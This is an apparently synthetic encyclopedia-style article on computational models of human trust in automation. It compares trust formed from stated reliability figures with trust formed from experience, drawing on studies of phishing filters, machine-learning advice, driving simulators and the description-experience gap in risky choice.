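# Computational Models of Human Trust in Automation: Trust from Description and Trust from Experience

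## What is trust in automation, and what is a model of it?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine or computer program will help them reach a goal when they cannot be sure that it will. Research on it developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In some of the early experiments, people ran simulated pasteurisation plants whose automatic controllers sometimes failed, and rated how much they trusted the controllers. The field now covers autopilots, driver aids, medical decision aids and advice from artificial intelligence. Some researchers model trust computationally, using equations or algorithms that predict how much a person will trust a system next, and whether they will use it, from what they have heard about it and seen it do.

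In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked people to classify vessels shown as small white dots on a sea chart. Participants used a set of rules to assign each vessel to one of six types, then stated how confident they were. An automated aid then displayed its own classification, which they could accept or reject. After seeing the correct answer, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that the aid would be right about the next vessel. The aid's accuracy changed over time. In one experiment, it was right about 95% of the time for forty vessels and about 55% of the time for the next forty, or the reverse, and participants were not told about the changes.

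The aid's *reliability* is the share of cases in which it is right. *Reliance* is following the aid's answer or, in other settings, leaving a whole job to the machine, as a pilot does with an autopilot. *Trust* is harder to define because it is a state of mind that nobody can observe directly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, and much later work has used this definition. The agent can be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter because someone who knew that the aid never erred would have no need to trust it, and neither would someone who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer.

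Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean other things, including an expectation, a willingness to put oneself at risk, and the state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. A participant may believe that the aid got eight of the last ten vessels right, feel well disposed towards it, intend to accept its next answer, and then run out of time. If trust meant accepting the answer, that participant would count as distrustful.

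### Calibration, misuse and disuse

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and Lee and See call trust that falls short of it "distrust". They also define resolution, the degree to which trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to the right function of a system and keeps up with changes over time. As an example of poor resolution, if a participant's slider stays between 73 and 77 while the aid's reliability swings between 55% and 95%, the estimates are right on average but almost useless at any given moment. The participants in the ship task were not well calibrated at the start. A period of low reliability also lowered their later estimates, even after the aid had become reliable again.

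Poor calibration can lead to *misuse*, which is relying on automation when one should not, or *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) links these terms to research on AI advice. It connects misuse to automation bias, in which people follow a recommendation instead of looking for information that might contradict it, and disuse to algorithm aversion, a scepticism towards algorithms that leads people to refuse their help.

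A single bad outcome doesn't prove that a person relied on an aid too much or too little. If the aid is right 95% of the time and the participant 70% of the time, and the participant can't tell in advance when the aid will be wrong, then accepting every answer is sensible, even though one in twenty will be wrong. Scoring reliance fairly in individual cases is a separate problem.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

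People tend to use the automation they trust, but not always. Of the other factors that affect use, confidence in one's own ability has the clearest evidence. In the ship task, Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants accepted the aid's advice more when they judged the aid more reliable than their own classification. A person who rates the aid at 80% may therefore keep rejecting its advice if they rate themselves at 90%. Lee and See report a similar pattern in a study of a car navigation aid, where the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another experiment they describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed equally well.

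People whose only job was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, whereas people with several other tasks missed many. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern as novices. The missed failures could reflect excessive trust, but Lee and See mention that busy operators may instead be dividing their attention sensibly between a system that rarely fails and tasks that need doing now. We cannot tell from the behaviour alone which explanation is right.

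Perceived risk also affects reliance. A participant whose opinion of the aid stays the same might accept its label when a mistake would lose them a point, but check it when a mistake could let a hostile vessel through. Inconvenience matters too, since switching on an automated system can take more time or effort than it saves. Operators also sometimes hand over control out of curiosity, accepting worse results for a while to find out how the machine behaves.

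### What trust is made of: three layers

In 2015, Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the reasons why trust varies into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust machines, shaped by culture, age and personality. *Situational trust* depends on how hard the task is, how busy the person is, what is at stake, and even the person's mood. *Learned trust* concerns the particular system.

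Learned trust has two parts in this scheme. The initial part comes from what the person knew before first using the system, such as its reputation or a figure for its accuracy. The dynamic part comes from watching the system succeed and fail during use. Trust from description and trust from experience are therefore both forms of learned trust. Later summaries don't always keep this division. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) places a person's pre-existing knowledge under dispositional trust and limits learned trust to experience with a specific system. The original division works better for a model of trust. "This aid is right nine times in ten" is a claim about one aid, and a person can check it against the aid's later performance, which isn't possible for a trusting temperament.

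The layers also matter at different times. A person's general readiness to trust has the most influence at the beginning, when they have little else to go on, and less as they gain experience. Trust measured before the first trial therefore reflects this general readiness more than trust measured after the hundredth.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The most common way to measure trust is to ask participants how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust the agent", or to have them give a number from 1 to 10. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn in their guide, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, that such scales reduce a changing state to a single value, and that researchers often write their own questions without validating them. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many questionnaires also fail to separate items about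 trust as an attitude from items about the intention to rely.

Another weakness is that most studies have given the questionnaire only once, at the end, so they cannot show how trust changed along the way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) instead tracked the trust of 75 people over 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and found that the aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did.

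In the ship task, participants use a slider to estimate the aid's reliability, and their estimates can be compared directly with its actual reliability. An estimate of 70% for an aid that is right 90% of the time is 20 points too low, whereas nobody can say whether a rating of "5 out of 7" on a trust scale is too low for that aid. However, the estimate measures a belief about the system, which is one part of trust and perhaps not all of it.

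Behavioural measures are based on what people do. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the advice. It is easy to collect, but it can be high even when the person ignores the advice. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the person is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 74% of cases even if the person never looks at the advice, because both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. A better measure is the switching rate. The person answers before and after seeing the advice, and researchers count how often they switch to the aid's answer when their first answer differed from it. This requires an experiment, because first answers are seldom recorded in everyday use. Researchers also record how long decisions take and how often people delegate them,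 and some add physiological signals such as skin conductance.

People's ratings of their trust do not always match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies that found a strong relationship between the two and others that found a wide gap. In one of the latter, Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. In another, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot, and the mismatch was large enough for the researchers to coin the phrase "trust reliance paradox". The mismatch is less of a paradox than the name suggests, because reliance depends on more than trust. One person can accept a piece of advice because they think highly of the aid, while another accepts it because they have no idea of the answer themselves. *From Trust in Automation to Trust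 in AI in Healthcare* (2025) therefore recommends collecting both self-reports and behaviour.

### The four parts of a model

Lee and See drew their theory as a diagram of boxes and arrows. In it, information about the automation shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, and trust combines with self-confidence and workload to produce an intention. The diagram cannot be used to calculate how far trust will fall after the next error. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues observe that most models of trust in automation are conceptual in this way, and that many have components that are hard to measure.

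A computational model has to produce a number that data can contradict. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this standard in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*. They kept 101 of 1,916 papers, each with a quantitative model of trust and an experiment to validate it. They excluded models that came solely from a regression on trust ratings collected in an earlier study, reasoning that these models were not conceived before the interaction and so could not have helped a robot make decisions. Their survey covers both robots that assess how far to trust others and robots that estimate how far people trust them, but only the estimates of people's trust are models of human trust.

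Any model of this kind must specify four things. The first is its inputs, the events that can change trust. The obvious candidates are the outcomes of the system's decisions and any information about its accuracy, but the modeller has to choose. For instance, people judge a system more harshly for failing at an easy task than at a hard one, and a model whose only input is "right" or "wrong" cannot reproduce that. The second is a quantity that carries the effect of past inputs forward from one occasion to the next. This is often a *hidden state*, a number that no one observes and that the researcher has to infer. The third is an update rule, which changes that quantity when an input arrives. The fourth is an output rule, which turns the quantity into observable behaviour, such as a rating or a choice.

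The ship task, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. A participant hears that the aid is right 80% of the time and believes it, so the hidden quantity starts at 80. The update rule moves it a tenth of the way towards 100 after each correct classification and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each error. The aid gets the first vessel right and the second wrong, so the quantity rises to 82 and then falls to 73.8. Under the output rule for the slider, the participant reports the quantity to the nearest whole number, giving 82 and then 74. Under the output rule for the choice, a participant who disagrees with the aid takes its answer if the quantity is higher than their confidence in their own. Someone who is 75% sure of their own answers would follow the aid after the first vessel and overrule it after the second, while someone who is 60% sure would follow it both times,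 even though the hidden quantity is the same for both people.

An experiment cannot observe the hidden state directly, so it tests the model's parts together, and a wrong output rule can look like a wrong update rule. If a participant stops accepting advice after two errors, their estimate of the aid may have fallen sharply, or it may have barely changed while their self-confidence rose. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the ship task also recorded the estimate and self-confidence. A model that represents trust as a single number with one fixed acceptance rule would have trouble explaining the task's results, because periods of low reliability made participants' estimates and acceptance rates diverge.

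The output can also affect the next input. In the ship task, whatever people decided, they saw whether the aid had been right. But an operator who takes a pump off automatic control no longer sees how the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this may help explain why people differ so much. Two operators may start with nearly the same trust, but one switches the controller on, watches it work and trusts it more, while the other stays with manual control and gets no evidence that would change their mind.

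## How does trust from description differ from trust from experience?

*Trust from description* is the trust a person forms from what others say or write about a system, such as a stated accuracy, a reputation or a colleague's warning. *Trust from experience* comes from using the system and observing its successes and failures. For example, one person might read in the manual that a ship-classifying aid is right 95% of the time, while another reads nothing and spends an afternoon watching it classify vessels. Both kinds of trust affect what people do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites experiments in which participants relied more on systems described as more accurate, and another in which they relied more on systems they had seen to be more accurate. It is less clear whether people trust a system equally when they read that it is 95% accurate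 and when they observe that accuracy themselves.

Outside experiments, most users have both some description of the automation and some experience with it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, found that malfunctions temporarily lowered trust and that transparent information before the drive prevented the drop.

"Descriptive trust", a shorter name for trust from description, does not seem to be an established term. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), like the review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, ties learned trust to experience of the technology, which leaves no obvious place for trust based on a system's stated accuracy. A related idea, the *description-experience gap*, is much better documented. It is the systematic difference between the judgements or choices people make from stated probabilities and those they make from outcomes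 they have sampled themselves.

### Told or experienced, said or done

People can learn about a system from a description or from experience, and in either case they can show their trust through a rating or an action, which gives four combinations. The examples below concern an e-mail filter that warns of phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords.

| | Said (a rating or estimate) | Done (reliance) |
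|---|---|---|
| **Told** | Ana reads that 95% of the warnings are correct and rates her trust at 6 out of 7 before seeing one. | Ana deletes the first message the filter flags, because of the figure she read. |
| **Experienced** | Ben sees nineteen correct warnings and one false alarm, and estimates that the filter is right 95% of the time. | After those twenty warnings, Ben deletes flagged messages without opening them. |

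Ana's rating and Ben's deletions differ both in how each person learned about reliability and in how trust was measured, so a researcher who compares them can't tell which difference explains the result. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. They varied the reliability of phishing warnings either through a description or through use, and in both cases they collected a trust rating and recorded whether people complied.

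The two columns can also conflict for the same person. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", in which people use a system they trust little or not at all, as an employee might if her company ordered her to delete every flagged message.

### The gap in choices between gambles

Psychologists found the gap by studying gambles, whose odds they could control exactly. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, used six pairs of gambles and 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read a description of each pair, with all the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press drew one outcome at random from that button's gamble, and students could press both buttons as often as they liked before choosing one gamble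 to play for money.

One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Someone who uses a dependable machine faces a similar choice, because checking its work takes a little effort every time, while accepting it unchecked causes a loss only when the machine fails. Among the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. When the rare event was a gain, the students who read the odds were instead more likely to gamble. Given a 10% chance of winning 32 points or a certain 3, 48% of them gambled, compared with 20% of those who had pressed the buttons.

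Across the six pairs, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every pair, the difference was in the direction expected if rare events had less influence on people who sampled than on people who read. Only about 25 students in each group faced any one pair, so the percentages for individual pairs are rough.

Later work found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was 9.7 points when measured by how often people chose as if a rare event mattered less after sampling, and 13.4 points when measured by how many choices fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between described gambles.

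The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of choice. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and about 7.5 when both were risky. With automation, a person who can check an answer by hand, with known effort and a certain result, is choosing between a safe and a risky option. A person who must pick between the aid's answer and their own guess has two risky options, so the results for gambles suggest a smaller gap there. Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap grew as the rare event became rarer, but only when one option was safe.

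*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* distinguishes the button experiment from two other common designs, in which every press pays out. In the partial-feedback design, people see only the outcome of the button they pressed, while in the full-feedback design they also see what the other button would have paid. The ship task resembles the full-feedback design. An operator who has switched off an automatic controller gets something closer to partial feedback. A preliminary analysis by Wulff and colleagues found that the gap between safe and risky options was about the same size in the partial-feedback design as in the button experiment.

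### Small samples

The best supported cause is that people try each option only a few times. The median student in the 2004 experiment pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times for each gamble. In the meta-analysis the median was 20 presses, and in 36% of cases people stopped before seeing every possible outcome, typically missing the rare one.

Suppose a system fails 5% of the time, with each failure independent of the others. The chance of ten uses without a failure is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60, so after ten uses about 60% of users have seen a perfect record. If they go by what they have seen, they will think the system slightly safer than the stated figure. The other 40% have seen at least one failure in ten uses, which is at least twice the true rate. The average failure rate that users observe is still 5%. It takes 14 uses before more than half of users have seen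 a failure, and about 8% still won't have seen one after 50.

Wulff and colleagues use the skewness of the binomial distribution to describe this lopsidedness:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p))

Here *p* is the probability of the event and *N* is the number of observations. For a failure rate of 5%, the skewness is about 1.3 after ten uses and 0.4 after a hundred. For an aid that fails 45% of the time, as the ship aid did in its bad periods, it is 0.06 after ten uses. Short trials are therefore most likely to overstate the reliability of systems that rarely fail. If those rare failures also do serious damage, this is a problem for anyone who lets staff try a system for a week before deciding how closely to supervise it.

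The students' choices reflected the outcomes they had sampled. In the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

People may stop sampling so early because small samples exaggerate the difference between the options, which makes the choice feel easier. Wulff and colleagues found that the average payoffs people had experienced differed between options by a median of about 40%, compared with 19% for the averages implied by the descriptions. If one aid has worked ten times without error and another has failed twice, the choice between them seems easy, even if the two aids are equally good.

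### Recency

People may also give more weight to the latest outcomes than to earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an early and a late half. The early half predicted 59% of final choices, and the late half predicted 75%. Because a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, this recency effect usually reduces its influence, even in a long sample. But if a user has just seen a failure, the effect makes the system look worse than its record.

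The wider evidence on recency was mixed until a meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues separated experiments in which people decided when to stop sampling from those in which the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Recency appeared only when people were free to stop. Forgetting is a poor explanation for this, since the fixed samples were longer on average and should have led to more forgetting. The meta-analysis does not settle which of two other explanations is right. People may stop soon after seeing something striking, which would make the last outcomes look influential. Or they may revise their opinion after every draw when they can stop at any time, but form it only at the end when they cannot.

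Applying either result directly to automation would be risky. Workers often can't choose when to stop observing a machine, so their experience resembles the fixed samples. But the ship task required a new estimate after every vessel, and earlier research on belief updating had found recency in such step-by-step tasks.

### Reading a probability and estimating one

Someone who has read a system's failure rate knows things that someone who has only watched the system does not, even if the watcher has a large sample and a perfect memory. A reader told that "it fails 5% of the time" knows both that failures happen and how often. The watcher has to estimate the rate, can never be certain of it, and after ten uses without a failure may not even know what a failure would look like. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, argue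 that this difference in what people know to be possible and certain causes much of the gap between description and experience, and that the gap is less robust than other researchers had assumed.

People may also weigh the number differently once they have it. In prospect theory, each outcome counts in proportion to a decision weight, which researchers infer from people's choices and can differ from the outcome's probability. People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than stated. A stated 5% chance might then affect a decision as much as a 10% chance should.

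People who learn from experience may not estimate probabilities at all. A user could average the outcomes of using the aid and of working alone, then pick the option with the higher average. Wulff and colleagues point out that this rule fits a large share of choices from experience. Among the analyses they reviewed that measured decision weights after sampling, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight and 14 found too much. Differences in method explain some of this conflict, and so does the mix of gambles, since the weights looked different when one option was safe. Of the proposed causes, differences in weighting have the least settled evidence.

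### Is the gap only sampling error?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that explaining the 2004 experiment required no new psychology. One of its gambles offered a 2.5% chance of 32 points. If 100 people draw from it eight times each, about 82 will see only zeros. Those people would understandably prefer the other button because they don't know the rare event exists, rather than because they give it too little weight.

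Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and checked how many choices prospect theory predicted. The students who sampled had never seen the true probabilities, and the theory predicted only 27% of their choices when it was applied to those probabilities. It predicted 69% when it was applied to the frequencies they had observed, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for students who had read the odds. Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates typically differed from the observed frequencies by 6 percentage points.

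If the gap between description and experience arose only because people saw too few rare events, it should vanish once they observe outcomes at the stated rate. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009), in *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?*, gave participants samples in which rare events occurred at that rate, but gaps of about 19 and 23 points remained in their two experiments. The gap also persisted when Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, had people sample the whole population of outcomes.

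Other tests gave less clear results. In some studies, researchers described to one person exactly the outcomes another had drawn, and found gaps of only 5 and 10 points. In the meta-analysis, the gap averaged 14.8 points across the methods for reducing or removing sampling error, and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Forcing people to take a hundred draws also changes how they search, so these experiments may have altered more than the sample. Wulff and colleagues therefore looked in the existing data for people whose observed frequencies happened to fall within 10% of the stated probabilities. The gap remained in five of the six gambles with enough such cases.

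*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, a study from 2011, found a gap between description and experience even when outcomes were equally likely. Undersampling of rare events can't explain a consistent difference there, because a short run of coin tosses is as likely to contain too many heads as too few.

Fox and Hadar seem to have been right that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap between description and experience, but wrong that it is nearly the only one. In a model of trust, sampling error and the other causes belong in different places. A model that takes as its input the outcomes a particular user saw will reproduce sampling error without any special rule. If the user has had ten uses without a failure, the model receives ten successes and its estimate rises accordingly. The rest of the gap has to come from another part of the model, perhaps an update rule that favours recent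 outcomes or an output rule that treats a printed figure differently from a personal tally.

The output rule is somewhat doubtful because people's estimates and choices can disagree even when both come from the same experience. In a 2009 experiment by Barron and Yechiam, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Their choices seemed to give the large loss too little weight, yet they overestimated how often it occurred. A user like Ben might therefore overestimate how often the filter fails and still delete its flagged messages as if it never failed. Trust in automation may show a similar split. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust and performance* (2018), Chen, Mishler and colleagues found that feedback improved the calibration of both subjective and objective measures of trust, while a description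 of the system's reliability increased only subjective trust.

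## What do people do when told a system's reliability, and when they experience it?

Researchers have to vary description and experience separately in the same task to compare their effects. Chen and colleagues did this in two 2018 phishing experiments, in which participants judged e-mails with help from a detection system. Across the two, the researchers varied the system's reliability, the difficulty of the e-mails, whether participants read a description of the system's reliability, and whether they received feedback. Feedback improved the calibration of both ratings and behaviour, whereas the description only raised ratings.

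A description that raises everyone's trust rating by half a point improves calibration for users who trust a good filter too little, but worsens it for users who already trust a poor filter too much. Feedback after each message on whether the filter was right gives users more information than a percentage, because they can see which kinds of message it gets wrong and how often their own judgement would have been better. Feedback may therefore improve behaviour partly by teaching people to recognise phishing.

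Chen and colleagues argue that their results extend the description-experience gap from rare events to common ones. One explanation for the gap in experiments with gambles is that many people never saw the rare outcome. That explanation doesn't work for a system that errs often, because its users see an error within a few messages.

A percentage also doesn't show what kind of errors a system makes. Suppose two filters each handle 90 of 100 messages correctly. One wrongly flags ten genuine messages (false alarms), while the other lets ten phishing messages through (misses). Both are 90% accurate, but a user would have good reason to treat them differently. In a follow-up to the phishing work, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021) reported that both error type and the way reliability is communicated affect trust and performance (*Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability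 Affect Trust*).

### When the stated figure meets the record

Later experiments replaced the e-mail filter with a machine-learning model, a program that learns to make predictions from past cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

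*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that participants who read no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model in about 75% of cases, and switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither rate. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised both, but agreement only reached about 80%. That is low for a model that is right 95% of the time, since a less accurate participant who can't spot its errors would do best to agree every time.

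In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They added a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right. For each of 40 profiles, workers made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and its confidence, gave a final answer, and estimated the chance that the model was right.

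The instructions stated that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of a large earlier data set. After twenty profiles, workers learned their own score and that the model had got either 11 or 19 right. They then worked through twenty more profiles, and every group saw the same predictions for these. Half the workers always saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the other half always between 0.8 and 1.

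Before workers had seen the model's score, telling them it was 90% accurate rather than 60% had little effect. Among those whose model would get 11 of 20 answers right, the higher figure raised estimates of its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points and made workers switch to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often.

The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The "before" column covers the same workers as the figures above.

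| Measure | Stated accuracy (60% or 90%), before the score | Stated accuracy, after the score | Observed accuracy (55% or 95%), after the score | Confidence (low or high), after the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate that the model is right | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.35 | no clear effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.75 | no clear effect |
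| Rating of trust from 1 to 10 | 0.37 | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 | no clear effect |

Observed accuracy had a much larger effect on switching than stated accuracy did, but it also varied more, by 40 points rather than 30. Per point, observed accuracy changed workers' estimates of the model's accuracy about as much as stated accuracy did, but it changed their switching about three times as much. Workers seem to have used both numbers to estimate the model's accuracy, but relied mainly on its record when deciding whether to follow it.

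Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that giving so much weight to twenty cases may be irrational, but half the workers had good reason to doubt that the stated accuracy applied to these profiles. The results they saw would be very unlikely if it did. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 19 or more cases right about once in 1,900 sets of twenty, and one that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right about once in 17,000. The high stated accuracy increased switching and rated trust only when the model had also done well on the first twenty profiles. Yin and colleagues also found that the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy.

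The observed accuracy was only partly "experience", because workers saw the model's total score but never learned whether it was right about any particular profile. The score was itself a description, although of cases they had just worked on. The experiment shows that people give a lot of weight to a local track record, but it can't show how they react to a failure as it happens.

Workers also saw the model's score next to their own. On average, they got about 54% of the first twenty profiles right, so a typical worker in the high-accuracy groups saw their own score of 11 next to the model's 19. That comparison is a stronger reason to follow the model than either number alone.

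High confidence scores raised workers' estimates but had no reliable effect on their behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that the estimates rose because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Workers saw a confidence score from 0 to 1 before giving their own estimate on the same scale, so some may have roughly copied it. If so, part of the change in estimates is weak evidence of a change in trust.

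People may still be able to use confidence scores, despite this result. Each worker saw only high scores or only low ones, so nobody could follow the model's high-confidence predictions and reject its low-confidence ones. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, people did switch more often when the model was more confident.

### Does it help to explain the number?

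Stated accuracy may have so little effect because people don't understand it. He et al. tested this with a loan-approval task and a system with a stated accuracy of 75%. Participants made a decision, saw the system's advice and then decided again. Some received no information about accuracy, some received the figure, and some received the figure with an analogy to something more familiar.

Earlier research on medical risk gave mixed evidence that analogies work. In a study by Barilli and colleagues, people rated risks on a seven-point scale, with or without an analogy about drawing a red ball from a jar. The analogy lowered the average rating of a 1 in 100 risk from 3.5 to 2.5, and of a 1 in 900 risk from 3.1 to 2.1, but it did not make people better at telling the two risks apart. Galesic and colleagues had more success with familiar comparisons, such as the protection a car alarm gives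 against theft.

In the loan task used by He and colleagues, analogies slightly increased trust ratings when participants understood them, but didn't make reliance more appropriate. Participants with weaker number skills did not benefit either. The main experiment had 281 participants. In a second experiment, 248 participants each saw analogies from several domains, in case attitudes to a particular domain had hidden a benefit. The result was the same. Of the personal characteristics measured, only a general tendency to trust automated systems predicted both rated trust and reliance.

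He and colleagues suspect that participants understood the figure but overestimated their own ability. This explanation fits the evidence on self-confidence from other tasks, but the researchers present it as an idea for further study. The 75% figure may also have been too low to impress participants, since stated accuracies of 60% and 70% had no effect in the speed-dating experiments either.

### Wording and errors on the road

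*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of a reliability description affects trust. Thirty people sat in a driving simulator while an automated car drove through fog towards a junction. The system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. Its suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

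Before each of the 16 drives, participants read a description of the system in words. The 75% system, for instance, was described as having either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or a relatively low chance of failure. Whether the wording was positive or negative had no significant effect on trust or behaviour. Average trust on a five-point scale was 4.05 in the 100% group, 3.40 in the 75% group and 3.09 in the 50% group. In the same order, the groups followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions.

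We can infer almost nothing about trust from these rates, even though they look like excellent calibration. Participants could see the road, and they made the right choice in 98% of drives. The choices of a person who is always right will match a suggestion exactly when it is correct, which gives rates of 100%, 75% and 50% even if that person ignores the suggestions.

Other measures suggest that the most reliable system did change behaviour. Participants in the 100% group responded in about 1.0 second on average, compared with about 1.6 seconds in the 50% group, and reported less awareness of their surroundings. One of them said she had virtually stopped watching the road in the last few drives.

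The experiment can't separate the effect of description from that of experience, because the descriptions matched the systems' actual reliability. People whose system was right half the time also read that its chance of success was low. Experience had little opportunity to build up, since the researchers told participants before every drive that they would be using a new system from a different supplier. Each reliability group also had only ten people, and the analysis of trust appears to treat their 480 ratings as coming from 480 different people, which overstates how certain the result is.

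Li and colleagues also report slightly higher trust in drives designed around false alarms than in drives designed around misses. Earlier studies more often found that false alarms do more damage, because people notice them and learn to ignore the warnings. The new result isn't reliable enough to cast doubt on those findings. Its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, but Li and colleagues report it as below 0.05. They also describe the pedestrian as appearing in the false-alarm drives in one passage and in the miss drives in another, so it is unclear which error was the dangerous one.

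### Preferring one adviser and following another

People also form expectations from a label such as "an AI", which describes the source of a recommendation but gives no accuracy figure. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, examined whether people who prefer a human adviser take less notice of an AI's advice. In experiments with 138 and 578 participants, people stated their preference and then played an investment game in which their earnings depended on their choices. In each round they chose an amount to invest, received advice from either an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount.

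The researchers measured influence with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final amount − initial amount) / (advised amount − initial amount)

In the smaller experiment, participants moved on average 0.43 of the way from their planned investment to the adviser's recommendation. For example, a participant who planned to invest £40 and was advised to invest £60 would settle on £48.60. This weight on advice didn't differ detectably between AI and human advisers. The average preference was about 57 on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for AI, 50 indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. The larger experiment gave the same results.

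Kappes and colleagues published a larger series of these experiments in 2026 in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. It had more than 1,250 participants, according to a Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*. Participants could win or lose real money and received advice from either a computer or a person, assigned at random. Ракурс describes most participants as disliking AI, but both kinds of advice had the same influence. The researchers compare this with learning styles, since a person may prefer watching a video but learn more from a text. In the 2023 results, the average preference was only 7 points from indifference, so the dislike may have been mild.

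A conference abstract on the two earlier experiments, also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, suggests that preference and the use of advice are independent. That seems too strong, because the same abstract reports that people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. Preference may have a visible effect only when it is strong.

The design may also hide the most important effect of a preference, because participants couldn't choose their adviser. Outside the laboratory people usually can, and someone who never uses the AI adviser won't learn how good its advice is, just as an operator who keeps to manual control won't learn how reliable the automation is.

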